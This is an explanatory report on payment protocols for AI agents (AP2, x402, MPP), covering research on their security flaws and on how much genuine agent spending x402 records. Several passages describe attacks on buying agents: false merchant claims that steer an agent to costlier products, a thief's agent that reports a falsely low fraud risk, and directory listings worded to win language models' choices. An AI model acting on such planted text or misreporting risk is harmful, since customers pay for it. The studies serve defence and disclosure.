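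Louck and colleagues also took successful attacks from 27 models and checked which of them AP2's constraints would have caught. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 attempts to redirect the payment. A maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 attempts to raise the price, in which the attacker charged $401.35 for a $349 product. The same maximum accepted all 597 baskets with an unrequested extra, because it did not increase the total. A tight maximum rejected all 567 attacks in which the agent switched to a more expensive product, but a generous one would have accepted them.

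This check covered only payees and amounts. A line-item constraint like the one for the running shoes would also reject an extra that appeared as a separate item, or a switch to an unlisted product. Constraints thus protect customers well when they know exactly what they want, but less well when they leave the choice to the agent, which is a large part of the reason for using one.

The sample agent in the main experiments had no constraints. Louck and colleagues see this as a gap between the security document and the code that developers are likely to copy. However, that sample handles purchases that the customer approves in person, and AP2's design calls for constraints when the customer is away. Google's sample for absent customers limits the payees and the amount. But when the constraints are empty, the promised limit on the damage disappears, and the only safeguard left is the customer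 noticing a problem. A customer who sees a real shoe at its listed price can't tell that the agent passed over a cheaper pair because of a lie. AP2's software also accepts an empty list of constraints without reporting a violation, so a developer who forgot to add them might not find out.

The constraints can also be wrong before the customer signs them. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a customer asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the checkout may need authorization for up to $80, and that the payee will be decided later. Part of the agent is supposed to flag such differences, but a software update has made it too lenient. The customer sees the $80 maximum described as headroom for the checkout and approves it. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, with valid signatures and every constraint satisfied.

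Several things have to go wrong for this attack to work, including the customer approving an $80 limit. All are plausible, since people often approve screens they have barely read. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, reject any maximum above the customer's stated limit, and warn the customer if the mandate allows payment to anyone.

The camera attack is one of five demonstrations in their August 2026 study, which catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2 in five families:

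- manipulating what goes into a mandate (10 threats)
- making an action appear to come from someone with authority (9)
- tampering with the software, directories or connections that the parties trust (13)
- reusing records or attaching them to the wrong transaction (9)
- leaving gaps in the record of who was responsible (7)

They scored each threat under five ways of arranging the agents and their tools, and rated eight as high risk in at least one. The arrangement matters because AP2 leaves it to developers. If the buying and selling agents share a tool server, for example, an attacker who controls it can influence both sides of the deal. In another demonstration, a thief with a stolen card ran their own shopping agent and had it report a low risk of fraud. The payment companies accepted the report without checking where it came from.

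Eight outside experts scored a sample of the threats and agreed with the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This suggests that the scoring method is consistent. The scores measure how serious each attack could be, but don't estimate how often it would occur.

### A proposed defence

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which mostly works without having to judge whether a merchant's text is honest, a difficult task. To protect payment details, it lets the agent request only a single-use token for the logged-in customer, so the agent can't name an account to look up. To protect the basket, it records the products and prices that the merchant displayed and rejects any order with a different price, an undisplayed item or a total that doesn't add up. In their tests, these checks blocked both kinds of attack without rejecting any legitimate orders. Google accepted their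 report of the payment-details attack as a moderate-severity bug and was working on a fix when the paper appeared.

The checks stopped none of the 68 baskets that resulted from false factual claims, because those baskets matched the merchant's listing. To catch them, A-VIP asks the customer to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. This flagged all 68 but also interrupted honest purchases. In 24 test requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, A-VIP asked for confirmation in all 16 without a stated budget and in none of the 8 with one.

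The paper's claim that stating a budget removes unnecessary questions without weakening the protection seems too optimistic. If the customer allows $120 and a false claim moves the agent from an $89 shoe to one at $119, the purchase is within budget, so A-VIP does not ask the customer about it. It also does not ask when the attacker's product is the cheapest. An agent that tried to verify sellers' claims would do better in both cases, but a payment protocol alone cannot make an agent do that.

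### The FIDO Alliance and live use

In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which is best known for passkeys, a way to log in without a password. Google's head of payments, Stavan Parikh, says in PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* that the donation is meant to keep the protocol open and independent of any one platform. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent at the same time.

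The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a new working group on how agents identify themselves and act for users. According to PYMNTS, its existing payments group will review AP2 and Verifiable Intent and develop them further, so AP2 was a contribution to that process, not a finished FIDO standard. Kaushik says a main aim is to make different systems interpret consent and constraints the same way. For instance, if one wallet's $120 limit included delivery and another's didn't, the same signed permission would allow different purchases.

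AP2 shows little sign of live use so far. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test and had to build their own, because Google's published code covers only part of the protocol. Google's samples use imitation payment companies, and Google writes in its documentation that it expects customers to delegate purchases to agents "in the near future". It recommends that shops wanting to sell through Gemini today use the Universal Commerce Protocol, and add AP2 if they plan to accept purchases made when the customer is absent. The attack rates in these studies come from test systems and a consumer assistant that gives advice, so they do not measure losses by AP2 customers.

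## Payment inside a web request: x402

An agent that buys shoes or lunch goes through some form of checkout, with an order, a total and usually a card. Coinbase designed x402 for purchases that are too small and frequent for a checkout, such as a single database lookup.

The name x402 comes from the numbered codes that web servers send with their replies, such as 404 for "Not Found". Code 402 means "Payment Required". API Evangelist notes that the web's standard-setters reserved it about thirty years ago but never defined how it should work.

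### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent is planning a delivery route, and a traffic service sells the current travel time on any road for $0.001.

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the travel time.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay. If the server accepts several ways to pay, the agent picks one, but it can't make a counteroffer.
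3. The agent signs an authorization to transfer $0.001 in USDC to that address.
4. The agent sends the request again with the signed authorization attached.
5. The server forwards the authorization to a facilitator, which checks the signature and confirms that the agent's wallet holds enough money.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
7. The server sends the travel time, along with a reference for the transfer.

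The Block's *What is Coinbase's x402 protocol?* (2026) puts the average time from request to settlement at about two seconds.

The authorization in step 3 follows the EIP-3009 standard. Ethereum's *ERC-3009* specifies that the authorization contains the payer, the payee, the amount, the period in which it is valid, and a nonce, which is a number that works only once. Like a signed cheque, the authorization moves no money until someone presents it. The signature covers the amount and the payee, so neither the server nor the facilitator can take more than $0.001 or send the money elsewhere.

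A seller can run its own facilitator or use a hosted one. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes a hosted service that also screens payments against sanctions lists. The money goes directly from the buyer's address to the seller's, so the facilitator never holds it, but the seller relies on the facilitator to confirm payment and gives away its data if that confirmation is wrong. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, found that three facilitators handled 71% of x402's volume in May 2026. On Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, a single operator appeared to settle payments for 195 of 263 active sellers, so a fault at that operator could affect most of them.

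The money changes hands only in step 6, which determines who can lose at each point:

| Point in the exchange | Who holds the money | Who can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The server has named its price | Buyer | Nobody yet |
| The buyer has sent the authorization | Buyer | The buyer, if someone uses the authorization and the server still refuses the request |
| The facilitator has verified it | Buyer | The seller, if it delivers now and the transfer later fails |
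| The transfer has settled | Seller | The buyer, if the data is wrong or never arrives |

The buyer could spend the same balance elsewhere before the transfer settles, because verification does not set the money aside. Coinbase aims to complete 95% of verifications on Base within 60 milliseconds and 95% of settlements within 900 milliseconds. Waiting for settlement is slower but safer for the seller than delivering right after verification, which briefly gives credit to an anonymous program.

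### Paying a tenth of a cent

Card processors usually charge a fixed fee for each payment as well as a percentage. If the fixed fee were 30 cents, the traffic service would lose 29.9 cents on every request. Stripe's *Machine payments* sets a minimum of $0.50 for agents' card payments, the price of 500 requests. The service could sell requests in bundles of 500, but an agent that needs one travel time would be paying for 499 requests it has no use for.

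A stablecoin transfer costs much less. Coinbase's facilitator handles a seller's first 1,000 transactions each month for free and charges $0.001 for each one after that, which covers the network fee. The traffic service also charges $0.001 per request, so it keeps the $1 from its first 1,000 requests each month and nothing from later ones. If it sells 100,000 requests in a month, it takes in $100, pays $99 in fees, and has $1 left to cover its own costs.

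x402 thus makes a $0.001 payment possible, but a seller can't build much of a business on it. At one cent per request, 10,000 requests would bring in $100 for the same $9 in fees. Stripe's minimum for a stablecoin payment is also one cent.

Batching could make lower prices worthwhile. The buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller later claims thousands of vouchers in one transaction. The fees on 10,000 requests could fall below a cent in total. But Coinbase has withdrawn batching from its standard server software because a fault could let a server accept the buyer's payment without the seller receiving it.

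### What a card payment includes and x402 does not

Like other stablecoin transfers, a standard x402 payment is final once it settles, so a buyer who receives the wrong travel time depends on the seller for a refund. This hardly matters for a tenth of a cent, but prices among the AI services that Ling and colleagues examined in Coinbase's directory went as high as $34, with a median of one cent. Other developers have built escrow services on top of x402 that hold the money until the buyer has received the goods.

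The signature also doesn't show what the agent's principal asked for, a gap that AP2's mandates address. An optional addition to x402 has the server sign its offer and a receipt, so a buyer could at least prove what the seller promised. Coinbase's software omits this unless the developer adds it.

The payment also doesn't depend on delivery. The blockchain records that the traffic service received $0.001, but not whether the service sent back a travel time, an error message or nothing. Card networks don't check deliveries either, but a buyer who pays by card can dispute the charge.

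### Where the spending limits are

x402 limits the size of each payment but not an agent's total spending. The buyer signs either an exact amount or, for services whose cost varies, a maximum. An agent stuck in a loop could sign thousands of valid $0.001 authorizations, and x402 itself would not stop it from emptying the wallet.

The wallet or the agent's developer has to set any overall budget. Coinbase's software for buyers can cap each payment, cap the total over a rolling period, and restrict whom the agent pays. A cap of $5 a day would limit the route-planning agent to 5,000 requests a day. If the software can't tell whether a payment went through, it counts the money as spent. These controls are available for agents written in TypeScript but not Python, and the developer has to turn them on. The software also uses real money by default, so a developer who forgets to choose the test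 setting may not notice that an agent is paying in a loop until the wallet's balance has dropped.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers spending limits and time-limited permissions for Coinbase wallets on its agent platform. A limit outside the agent's program protects better than one inside it, because an attacker who took over the program could change any settings it contains.

### Five conditions for a safe deployment

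Ling and colleagues set out five properties that a correct x402 deployment must keep:

- *Payment integrity*: the seller delivers only if the blockchain records a payment from this buyer to this seller.
- *Value consistency*: the payment covers the price.
- *Context binding*: an authorization buys only the item for which the buyer signed it.
- *Authorization uniqueness*: an authorization works once.
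- *Execution conservation*: the seller starts costly work only after the payment has settled or something has locked the money.

They then tested official software and live services, and found violations of all five.

Context binding failed most widely, because the signed authorization specifies a payee and an amount but no item. Servers have to match the payment to the item themselves, and none of Coinbase's four official software kits did so reliably. The Java kit compared the item with the request, but it read the item's name from a part of the message that the signature doesn't cover. In all 100 trials, a payment for one item bought a different item at the same price. The seller still receives the right amount, so the financial loss is limited. The harm is greater if the second item is sold out or restricted to certain customers. Of 868 hosts in Coinbase's directory, 331 sold several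 items at the same price.

Authorization uniqueness failed less often. The researchers sent 20 simultaneous requests with one authorization through Coinbase's live facilitator and repeated this 50 times. In 6% of the rounds, their test shop delivered twice for one payment. The blockchain correctly accepted the authorization only once, but the shop had already sent the second copy. Another developer reported a similar incident in ordinary use, in which four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of payment.

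One of nine official connectors for web servers let buyers get files without paying. When a shop using that connector answered a paid request by redirecting the buyer to a file stored elsewhere, the payment never settled.

The largest losses came from AI services that charge by the length of the answer. Such a service can't know the price in advance, so the buyer signs for a maximum amount and the service collects the actual price afterwards. On a live deployment by Thirdweb, a blockchain software company, the researchers set a maximum of one cent and sent 50 requests at once. Every request passed the check because none of the others had yet reduced the balance. The service delivered about 4.7 cents' worth of text and collected a tenth of a cent, losing 98% of its revenue. In another test, a service whose facilitator settled at most ten payments a second received 50 requests within a second.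 It answered all 50 but collected payment for only five.

These design faults are serious, but few sellers used the setup that causes them. Only 39 directory entries used ceilings, and 16 of those responded when the researchers checked. The researchers counted weakly configured services but did not estimate how much had been stolen, which would be hard for an outsider to determine because unpaid deliveries leave no trace on the blockchain.

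### Why a fair price for hidden reasoning is hard to set

Many AI models reason at length before answering, and the customer sees only the answer. Two requests can produce identical answers at very different cost to the seller. Ling and colleagues also prove that this problem has no perfect fix.

Suppose a seller spends one cent answering an ordinary request and 16 cents answering one written to provoke long reasoning. If the seller charges one cent per request, an attacker can get 16 cents' worth of computing for one cent. If it charges 16 cents, ordinary customers pay 16 times the cost of their answers. The best compromise is four cents, which overcharges ordinary customers fourfold and undercharges the attacker fourfold.

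More generally, let P be the price of a particular visible answer, and let L and H be the lowest and highest costs of producing it. The overcharge is P/L and the undercharge is H/P. Their product is H/L whatever the price, so at least one of them must be the square root of H/L or more.

The proof covers only prices that depend on the visible answer. It does not apply if the seller also bills for the hidden reasoning, but the customer then has to trust the seller's count. The researchers estimate that an attacker could inflate costs by 35 to 3,213 times across ten models. These estimates are less certain than the proof because they rely on published figures for hidden reasoning, which the researchers could not measure directly.

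### Paid but refused, served but unpaid

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, independently found some of the same weaknesses. They sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a live service on a test network, where the money has no value. In the worst round, the service delivered 248 times but collected only one payment.

They also found a way to make the buyer pay without receiving anything. Anyone who sees an authorization on its way to the server can submit it to the blockchain first. The seller still gets the money, but the server's own attempt to collect fails, so it refuses the request. The attacker gains nothing directly and pays a network fee of around a cent, so the attack is poorly suited to $0.001 purchases. EIP-3009 includes a safer form of transfer that only the payee can submit, but x402 uses the form that anyone can submit, which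 lets a facilitator act for the seller.

A more ordinary mistake lets people read paid content for free. Web systems often keep copies of pages to answer later requests faster. When nginx, a common web server, was set to do this, all 1,000 unpaid requests received content that an earlier customer had bought. No unpaid request received it when the seller's reply included an instruction not to store it. One live test service had the same leak.

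The remaining payment attack deserves less weight. Blockchains occasionally discard a recent block, and a payment in it can disappear after the seller has delivered. Li and colleagues report unpaid deliveries in up to 5.18% of cases, but their simulation assumed that 5% of recent payments would disappear, and they saw no such reversal on the public test network. Waiting for 12 more blocks reduced the measured risk to almost nothing but took a median of 25 seconds, which is long for a travel-time request.

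### Steering an agent before it pays

An agent first has to find a service. Coinbase runs a directory called the Bazaar, where agents can search for services that accept x402. Li and colleagues simulated such a directory with a public catalogue. For each search, a language model received a shortlist of up to ten services and chose one.

When the researchers added a single listing with a name and description written to appeal to language models, the three models tested chose it in 69% to 72% of cases. A single fake listing with merely realistic details was chosen in 27.5%. The persuasive wording seems to have made a large difference, and the seller could benefit from it without exploiting a flaw in the payment system.

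Adding five realistic fakes raised the attacker's share to 60.2%, compared with the 50% that five entries in a full shortlist of ten would win if the model chose at random. The fakes won 93.3% of choices among document services but only 13% to 20% among cryptocurrency services, because agents had many more genuine cryptocurrency services to choose from.

### What developers have fixed

Ling and colleagues reported the payment flaws to Coinbase in November 2025 and to Thirdweb in January 2026. Li and colleagues also reported their findings to Coinbase. In March 2026, x402's developers added a two-minute memory of payments in progress on the Solana blockchain, so a facilitator can reject duplicates. Ling and colleagues call this a partial fix because it didn't cover Base and similar networks.

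Coinbase now says in its documentation that its system protects against reuse of an authorization. The documentation also describes a "pending" reply for transfers slow to confirm. The server should then check on the original transfer, because requesting a new payment might charge the buyer twice. Another optional feature gives each request an identifier, so a repeated request returns the original answer. Developers have to add this feature themselves, as with signed receipts.

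The weakness in context binding appears to remain. Coinbase lists the amount, recipient, network and expiry time among the things a buyer signs, but not the item. Ling and colleagues recommend that the buyer also sign a code computed from the whole request, so that the signature would not work for any other request. This would require changing the protocol, but sellers can already avoid most unpaid deliveries by waiting for settlement.

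The Bazaar also remains easy to enter. A service needs only one successful payment to appear there, and its owner can make that payment. Coinbase has no procedure for removing a listing, though inactive services gradually drop out of the search results. Coinbase advises developers to treat the Bazaar as "a catalog, not an endorsement", to check an unfamiliar service before paying, and to set spending limits.

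### The foundation and the competing standard

Coinbase released x402 in May 2025, and later that year announced plans with the internet company Cloudflare for an independent foundation. The Linux Foundation published a statement of intent in April 2026 and launched the x402 Foundation that July, when Coinbase completed the handover of the protocol. The foundation's 40 members range from card networks to blockchain organisations, but don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Coinbase now shares control of the standard, but still runs the Bazaar and one of the largest facilitators.

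Stripe belongs to the foundation and added support for x402 in February 2026. A month later, Stripe and Tempo, a company whose blockchain Stripe helped create, published an alternative called the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). The two companies submitted MPP as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

MPP uses the same exchange, a 402 reply followed by a second request with payment, but leaves the means of payment as a separate choice. Machine Payments Protocol's *Frequently asked questions* lists stablecoins, cards and Lightning (a network for small bitcoin payments) as already in use. In an MPP session, a seller can charge in steps of less than a cent and settle once the total reaches a cent, so the traffic service could serve ten requests before settling. Apify's *How agents pay for things with Machine Payments Protocol (MPP)*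 adds that MPP includes a standard way to retry a request safely, which x402 offers as an option. Sellers who use Stripe can also issue refunds through its usual tools, but Stripe's $0.50 minimum for cards applies here too.

x402 has meanwhile moved beyond stablecoins. In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) introduced Agent Pay for Machines, which gives each agent a credential, enforces spending limits, and guarantees settlement by card or stablecoin. The guarantee protects sellers from the unpaid deliveries described above, though it doesn't promise buyers a way to reverse a bad purchase.

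In October, Mastercard followed with a tool built on x402 that runs advertising campaigns for small businesses. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the owner of a snack company gives her agent a $400 budget. The agent buys images, music and a script, then pays for advertising on social media. Mastercard's product chief, Jorn Lambert, told Roberts that x402 works as a messaging language for whatever form of payment both sides accept. He had been more cautious in June, telling Fortune (2026) that he was less certain about payments between machines than about chatbots' role in ordinary online shopping, though he expected some version of machine payments to develop.

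## How much AI agents actually buy

x402 payments are easier to count than most other purchases by agents, because each one leaves a record on a public blockchain. The record shows which wallet paid, which wallet received the money, and how much. It doesn't show whether an AI agent made the payment, or whether one person controls both wallets.

### 138 million payments

By September 2026, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the Base network, compared with about 1,500 in mid-2025, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. More than 87% were for ten cents or less. The total is for payments, not users or dollars, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*.

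Much of the genuine spending goes to developer tools. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* lists web scraping (at one cent per query), browser sessions and image generation. Levine, who invests in cryptocurrency companies, bought the data for the article through x402 for $0.47.

Although most payments are tiny, most of the money is in larger ones. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value by early 2026, up from 49% a year earlier. If an agent made 99 payments of one cent and one of $20, for example, the $20 payment would account for 95% of its spending and raise its average payment to 21 cents.

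The average is a poor measure of the typical payment. Visa and the data company Artemis counted 109.6 million x402 transactions worth $15.0 million up to April 2026, after removing tests and wash trades, in which people trade with themselves to fake activity. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, possibly meaning the median, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents.

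The number of x402 payments grew fastest in late 2025. In October, a cryptocurrency project called PING launched a token that people could get only by paying through x402 (BTC-ECHO, *100 Millionen KI-Transaktionen*), and Chainalysis linked the surge to it. PING explains the start of the surge better than its peak, though. It attracted many wallets, but most of the payments came later, from far fewer wallets that each paid much more often. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted about 4 million payments on Base from mid-September to the end of October, then 64 million in November and 43 million in December. The number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December.

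### Why the monthly totals disagree

Bloomberg, using figures from the protocol's website, x402.org, reported that agents had spent $24 million in 30 days. Levine found about $3 million for the same period in data from the analytics company Allium. An analyst at Artemis then removed wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles, which left $1.6 million.

The $24 million shown on x402.org may also have been out of date. ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives its period as 5 February to 7 March 2026. According to Particle News, the website still showed $24.24 million, from 72.41 million transactions, in June. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) gives almost the same numbers for July. But Ling and colleagues found only about 145,500 payments a day on Base in the first half of 2026, or 4.4 million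 in 30 days. A total of 72 million transactions fits late 2025 much better.

Totals also depend on which transfers count as x402. Any application can use the same signed authorizations as x402, and the blockchain doesn't record their purpose. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counts every such transfer on five blockchains in August 2026. Of the $2.59 billion total, 88% went through one contract that people used to move their own USDC between blockchains, not to buy anything.

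Ling and colleagues used a narrower rule, counting a transfer only if it used a signed authorization and was submitted by one of 30 known x402 facilitators. Over their study period, this reduced the total on Base from $772 million to $44 million.

### Following the money after a payment

The study covers the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, in which Ling and colleagues found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44,121,383.81. That averages about 32 cents each. (Chainalysis's count is only slightly higher although it covers about 16 months, so the two probably use different rules.)

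The researchers wanted to know how many of these payments were between independent parties. Investigators of fake trading on cryptocurrency exchanges usually look for signs of automation, such as payments at regular intervals, in identical amounts, from wallets that share a source of money. Payments by honest agents can show all of these signs. For example, an agent that monitors traffic might pay $0.001 every minute from one of a hundred wallets that its developer funds together.

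Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money left the control of whoever had supplied it. They traced who had funded each paying wallet, grouped wallets that appeared to belong together, and tracked where the seller's revenue went. They did not group wallets based on a shared funder if that funder was an exchange or another service that funds many unrelated people. The payment looks like an ordinary sale if the traffic service keeps the agent's money or spends it elsewhere, but if the service sends the money back to the developer who funded the agent, the developer has probably been paying themselves.

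They sorted the payments into three categories:

| Category | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Value | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money stayed in a fully closed loop | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% | 82 cents |
| Internal | Payer and seller belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% | 9 cents |
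| Unattributed | The researchers found no link between payer and seller | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% | 63 cents |

Almost all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other on 28 November. According to Crowdfund Insider, Chainalysis treats a wallet's payments to itself as tests that may come before real use. That interpretation is reasonable for a developer trying out x402, but not for wallets that pay themselves millions of times.

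The largest internal group belonged to an operator called lnpay. A funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving address. The address took in $415,765 and returned $408,848 of it to the funder. Ling and colleagues classed the payments as internal, not fictitious, because the remaining $6,917 left this loop.

Payments like these cost the operator little because the facilitator covers the network fee. The researchers estimate that repeating all 136.7 million settlements would cost about $355,583 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample of fees, was $142,996. The operator needs some money to circulate but gets nearly all of it back. It may also gain from the activity, since the index x402scan ranks services by transaction count and some tokens are marketed on x402's growth.

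When Coinbase started charging $0.001 per settlement on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell by about 684,000. At that price, settling lnpay's payments would have cost roughly $31,500, several times the money it failed to recover. The fall may mean that free settlement had encouraged the activity, but some operators were also winding down that month, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

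### How much could be real

Ling and colleagues put independent demand between about $670 and $72,000 a day. The lower bound counts only the $187,861 of unattributed money that went to services listed in Coinbase's directory, the Bazaar. The upper bound counts all $20.3 million that they did not class as fictitious.

The gap is wide mainly because nobody can tell from the blockchain who received most of the unattributed money. Some of it may have gone to private services that never joined the directory. The lower bound is also less certain than it looks, since failing to find a link between a buyer and a listed seller doesn't prove they are independent.

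The internal payments are the hardest to interpret. Suppose a company sells AI services to a thousand customers who pay by card. It gives each customer's agent a wallet, fills the wallets from its own account, and records each use of a service by moving a cent back to itself. The customers and their purchases are real, but every x402 payment is bookkeeping inside one company. Some of lnpay's traffic could be like this, since it advertises a payment gateway. Ling and colleagues make no claim about any operator's intentions. They argue only that such payments shouldn't count as separate purchases, just as a payment company's internal records don't count as shop sales.

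Wallets that paid listed services were usually busier at some hours than others, as one would expect if people set the agents' tasks. Most fictitious and internal payers made payments at nearly the same rate around the clock. But a minority of the internal payers also had a strong daily rhythm, which suggests that real customers were behind some of them.

Shared funding is the only evidence for some of the groups. If the members of all those groups were in fact independent, the share of payments that are fictitious or internal would fall from 85% to 72%. The researchers also trained statistical models to classify the unattributed payers, and the models labelled 88% of them as behaving like manufactured traffic. This is weak evidence, because the models were trained on people's guesses about 438 wallets, and those people may have mistaken ordinary automation for fake activity.

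### How many of the payers are agents

A payment between independent parties can still come from an ordinary script. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, tried to estimate how much of x402's volume came from AI agents. Hodge started with $52.7 million on three blockchains and removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million, about half.

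Hodge then applied two definitions of an agent. Under the looser one, a wallet counted as an agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required the wallet to keep this up for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or pay more than one seller. The looser definition covered 7.5% of the remaining money, about $1.9 million, and the stricter one covered 0.6%, about $154,000.

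The requirement for varying amounts is questionable because it would exclude an agent that only buys travel times at $0.001 and could include a script that buys data at different prices. Hodge acknowledges that the method may miss single-purpose agents.

Bitquery describes a wallet that sent 13.2 million payments to one address on Base over 52 days, about three per second, at 183,820 different prices. The wallet could belong to a large customer of a service that charges by use, or to an operator paying itself, and the payments alone don't show which. Tracing the money hasn't settled the question yet, because the receiving address has hardly spent any.

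Chainalysis sees signs that use is becoming more regular. Of the wallets that first received money in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6% received more within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. Both figures cover only wallets that made payments on at least two days, which excludes many one-off trials. BTC-ECHO reports that the median time from funding a wallet to its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. But operators who circulate their own money also refill wallets and use them quickly. In one of the groups that Ling and colleagues found, the seller funded a paying wallet and got its money back 16 seconds later.

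### A registry full of placeholders

Counts of registered agents have similar problems. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where anyone can list an agent and others can review it, so that an agent can check a stranger before paying. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied its registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found 173,473 registrations, but most were placeholders. Roughly 12,000 agents had a valid description and listed a service: 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. The researchers didn't establish how many of those services worked.

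The reviews were no more reliable. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Owners can't review their own agents directly, but they can do it from another wallet. Xiong and colleagues found that 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, shared a funder with other reviewers. A shared funder doesn't prove coordination, but the largest groups also gave many agents the same scores and labels, so their reviews probably weren't independent.

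Changing an agent's score is also cheap. On Base, the median cost of submitting a review was $0.0027. If an agent has one review of 80 out of 100, a second review of 100 raises its average to 90. The registry doesn't enforce the 100-point scale, so one extreme score can outweigh all the others. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about minus 155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

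Few of these agents earned much. On Base, the median agent's wallet received $0.70 in payments that Xiong and colleagues could attribute to it, and the mean was $16.74. These totals leave out payments that passed through shared wallets or escrow, and they may include ordinary USDC transfers because the researchers counted every signed authorization.

### Personal agents and selling agents

Much less is publicly known about what people buy through personal agents such as Meta's Muse or ChatGPT with its Wallet. Circle told Chainalysis that card networks suit purchases a consumer starts, while stablecoins suit payments between machines. Card purchases leave no public record, so outsiders depend on company disclosures, which so far suggest low use. DoorDash and Uber have seen relatively few orders from agents, and Instant Checkout attracted few merchants and converted poorly for Walmart.

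Even rare consumer purchases could exceed the visible spending on x402. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users had bought one $48 teapot through Instant Checkout, they would have spent $3.4 million, about 18 times the lower bound for independent x402 demand.

In the consumer purchases described so far, the seller is usually an ordinary shop. Most x402 sellers are servers with a posted price, and few earn much. The 25,163 Bazaar listings that accepted payment on Base used only 811 receiving addresses, and 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026, and that fewer than 6% of July's sellers made a sale in August. But about 1,300 sellers received at least ten payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still selling in August.

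The payments also give little sign of agents trading with each other. Ling and colleagues found almost no money flowing in both directions between wallets or passing from one seller to the next, as it often would in a market where agents both bought and sold. Most payments ran from a group of wallets to one central address, and the busiest sellers shared hardly any customers. This suggests that few sellers were also active buyers. It doesn't suggest fakery, because ordinary data services would produce the same pattern.

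Some purchases are from selling agents. The Agent Commerce Protocol, from the company Virtuals Protocol, lets a client hire an agent for a job and pay through escrow. It is separate from OpenAI and Stripe's similarly named standard. Xiong and colleagues found 668 reviews on Base that cited payments into this escrow. The true number of such jobs is probably higher, since few reviews cite any payment. Virtuals' facilitator handled about 2 million of the settlements that Ling and colleagues counted, worth $4.3 million. Even if all of these paid selling agents, they would make up 1.5% of x402 payments on Base and about 10% of the value.

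## How buying agents choose among offers

Agents rarely buy from businesses that reply with their own offers, so real sales give little evidence of how an agent would choose among several offers. The main evidence comes from a simulated market that Microsoft released in October 2025. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had agents act as both the customers and the businesses in this market and measured how much the customers gained.

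### A market of 100 customers and 300 businesses

In one version the businesses are Mexican restaurants, and in the other they are home improvement contractors. Each customer wants one to three dishes or jobs, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating or a background-checked crew. A program generated all the customers, menus and prices. Prices for the same dish vary by restaurant, and only some of the restaurants with the right dishes also have the right extras.

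Buying and selling agents can both send text messages and fetch new ones. Only buying agents can search or pay, and only selling agents can propose orders. Search results contain only names and descriptions, so a buying agent has to message restaurants to ask about the menu or seating before it pays for a proposal.

Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times with each model. They used three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three small models that anyone can download (GPT-OSS-20b and two versions of Qwen3). Each buying agent had the average price of what its customer wanted and instructions to find the lowest price from a business that met every requirement.

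Each purchase's score is U = V × F − P, where U is the customer's utility, or net gain, and P is the price. V is the value of having the request met, set at twice the average price. F is 1 if the purchase includes every required item and extra, and 0 if anything is missing.

Suppose the requested meal costs $20 on average, so V is $40. If the first offer fits the request and costs $24, accepting it gives the customer $16. If a later offer also fits and costs $18, it would give the customer $22, so an agent that took the first offer has cost its customer $6. If the agent instead accepts a $15 offer that lacks a required dish, the customer ends up with −$15, which is worse than buying nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of U over all customers.

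### Perfect and ordinary search

For comparison, Bansal and colleagues calculated what customers would gain under four simple rules that involve no conversation:

- picking at random among restaurants with the right dishes
- picking the cheapest of those, whatever its extras
- picking at random among restaurants with the right dishes and extras
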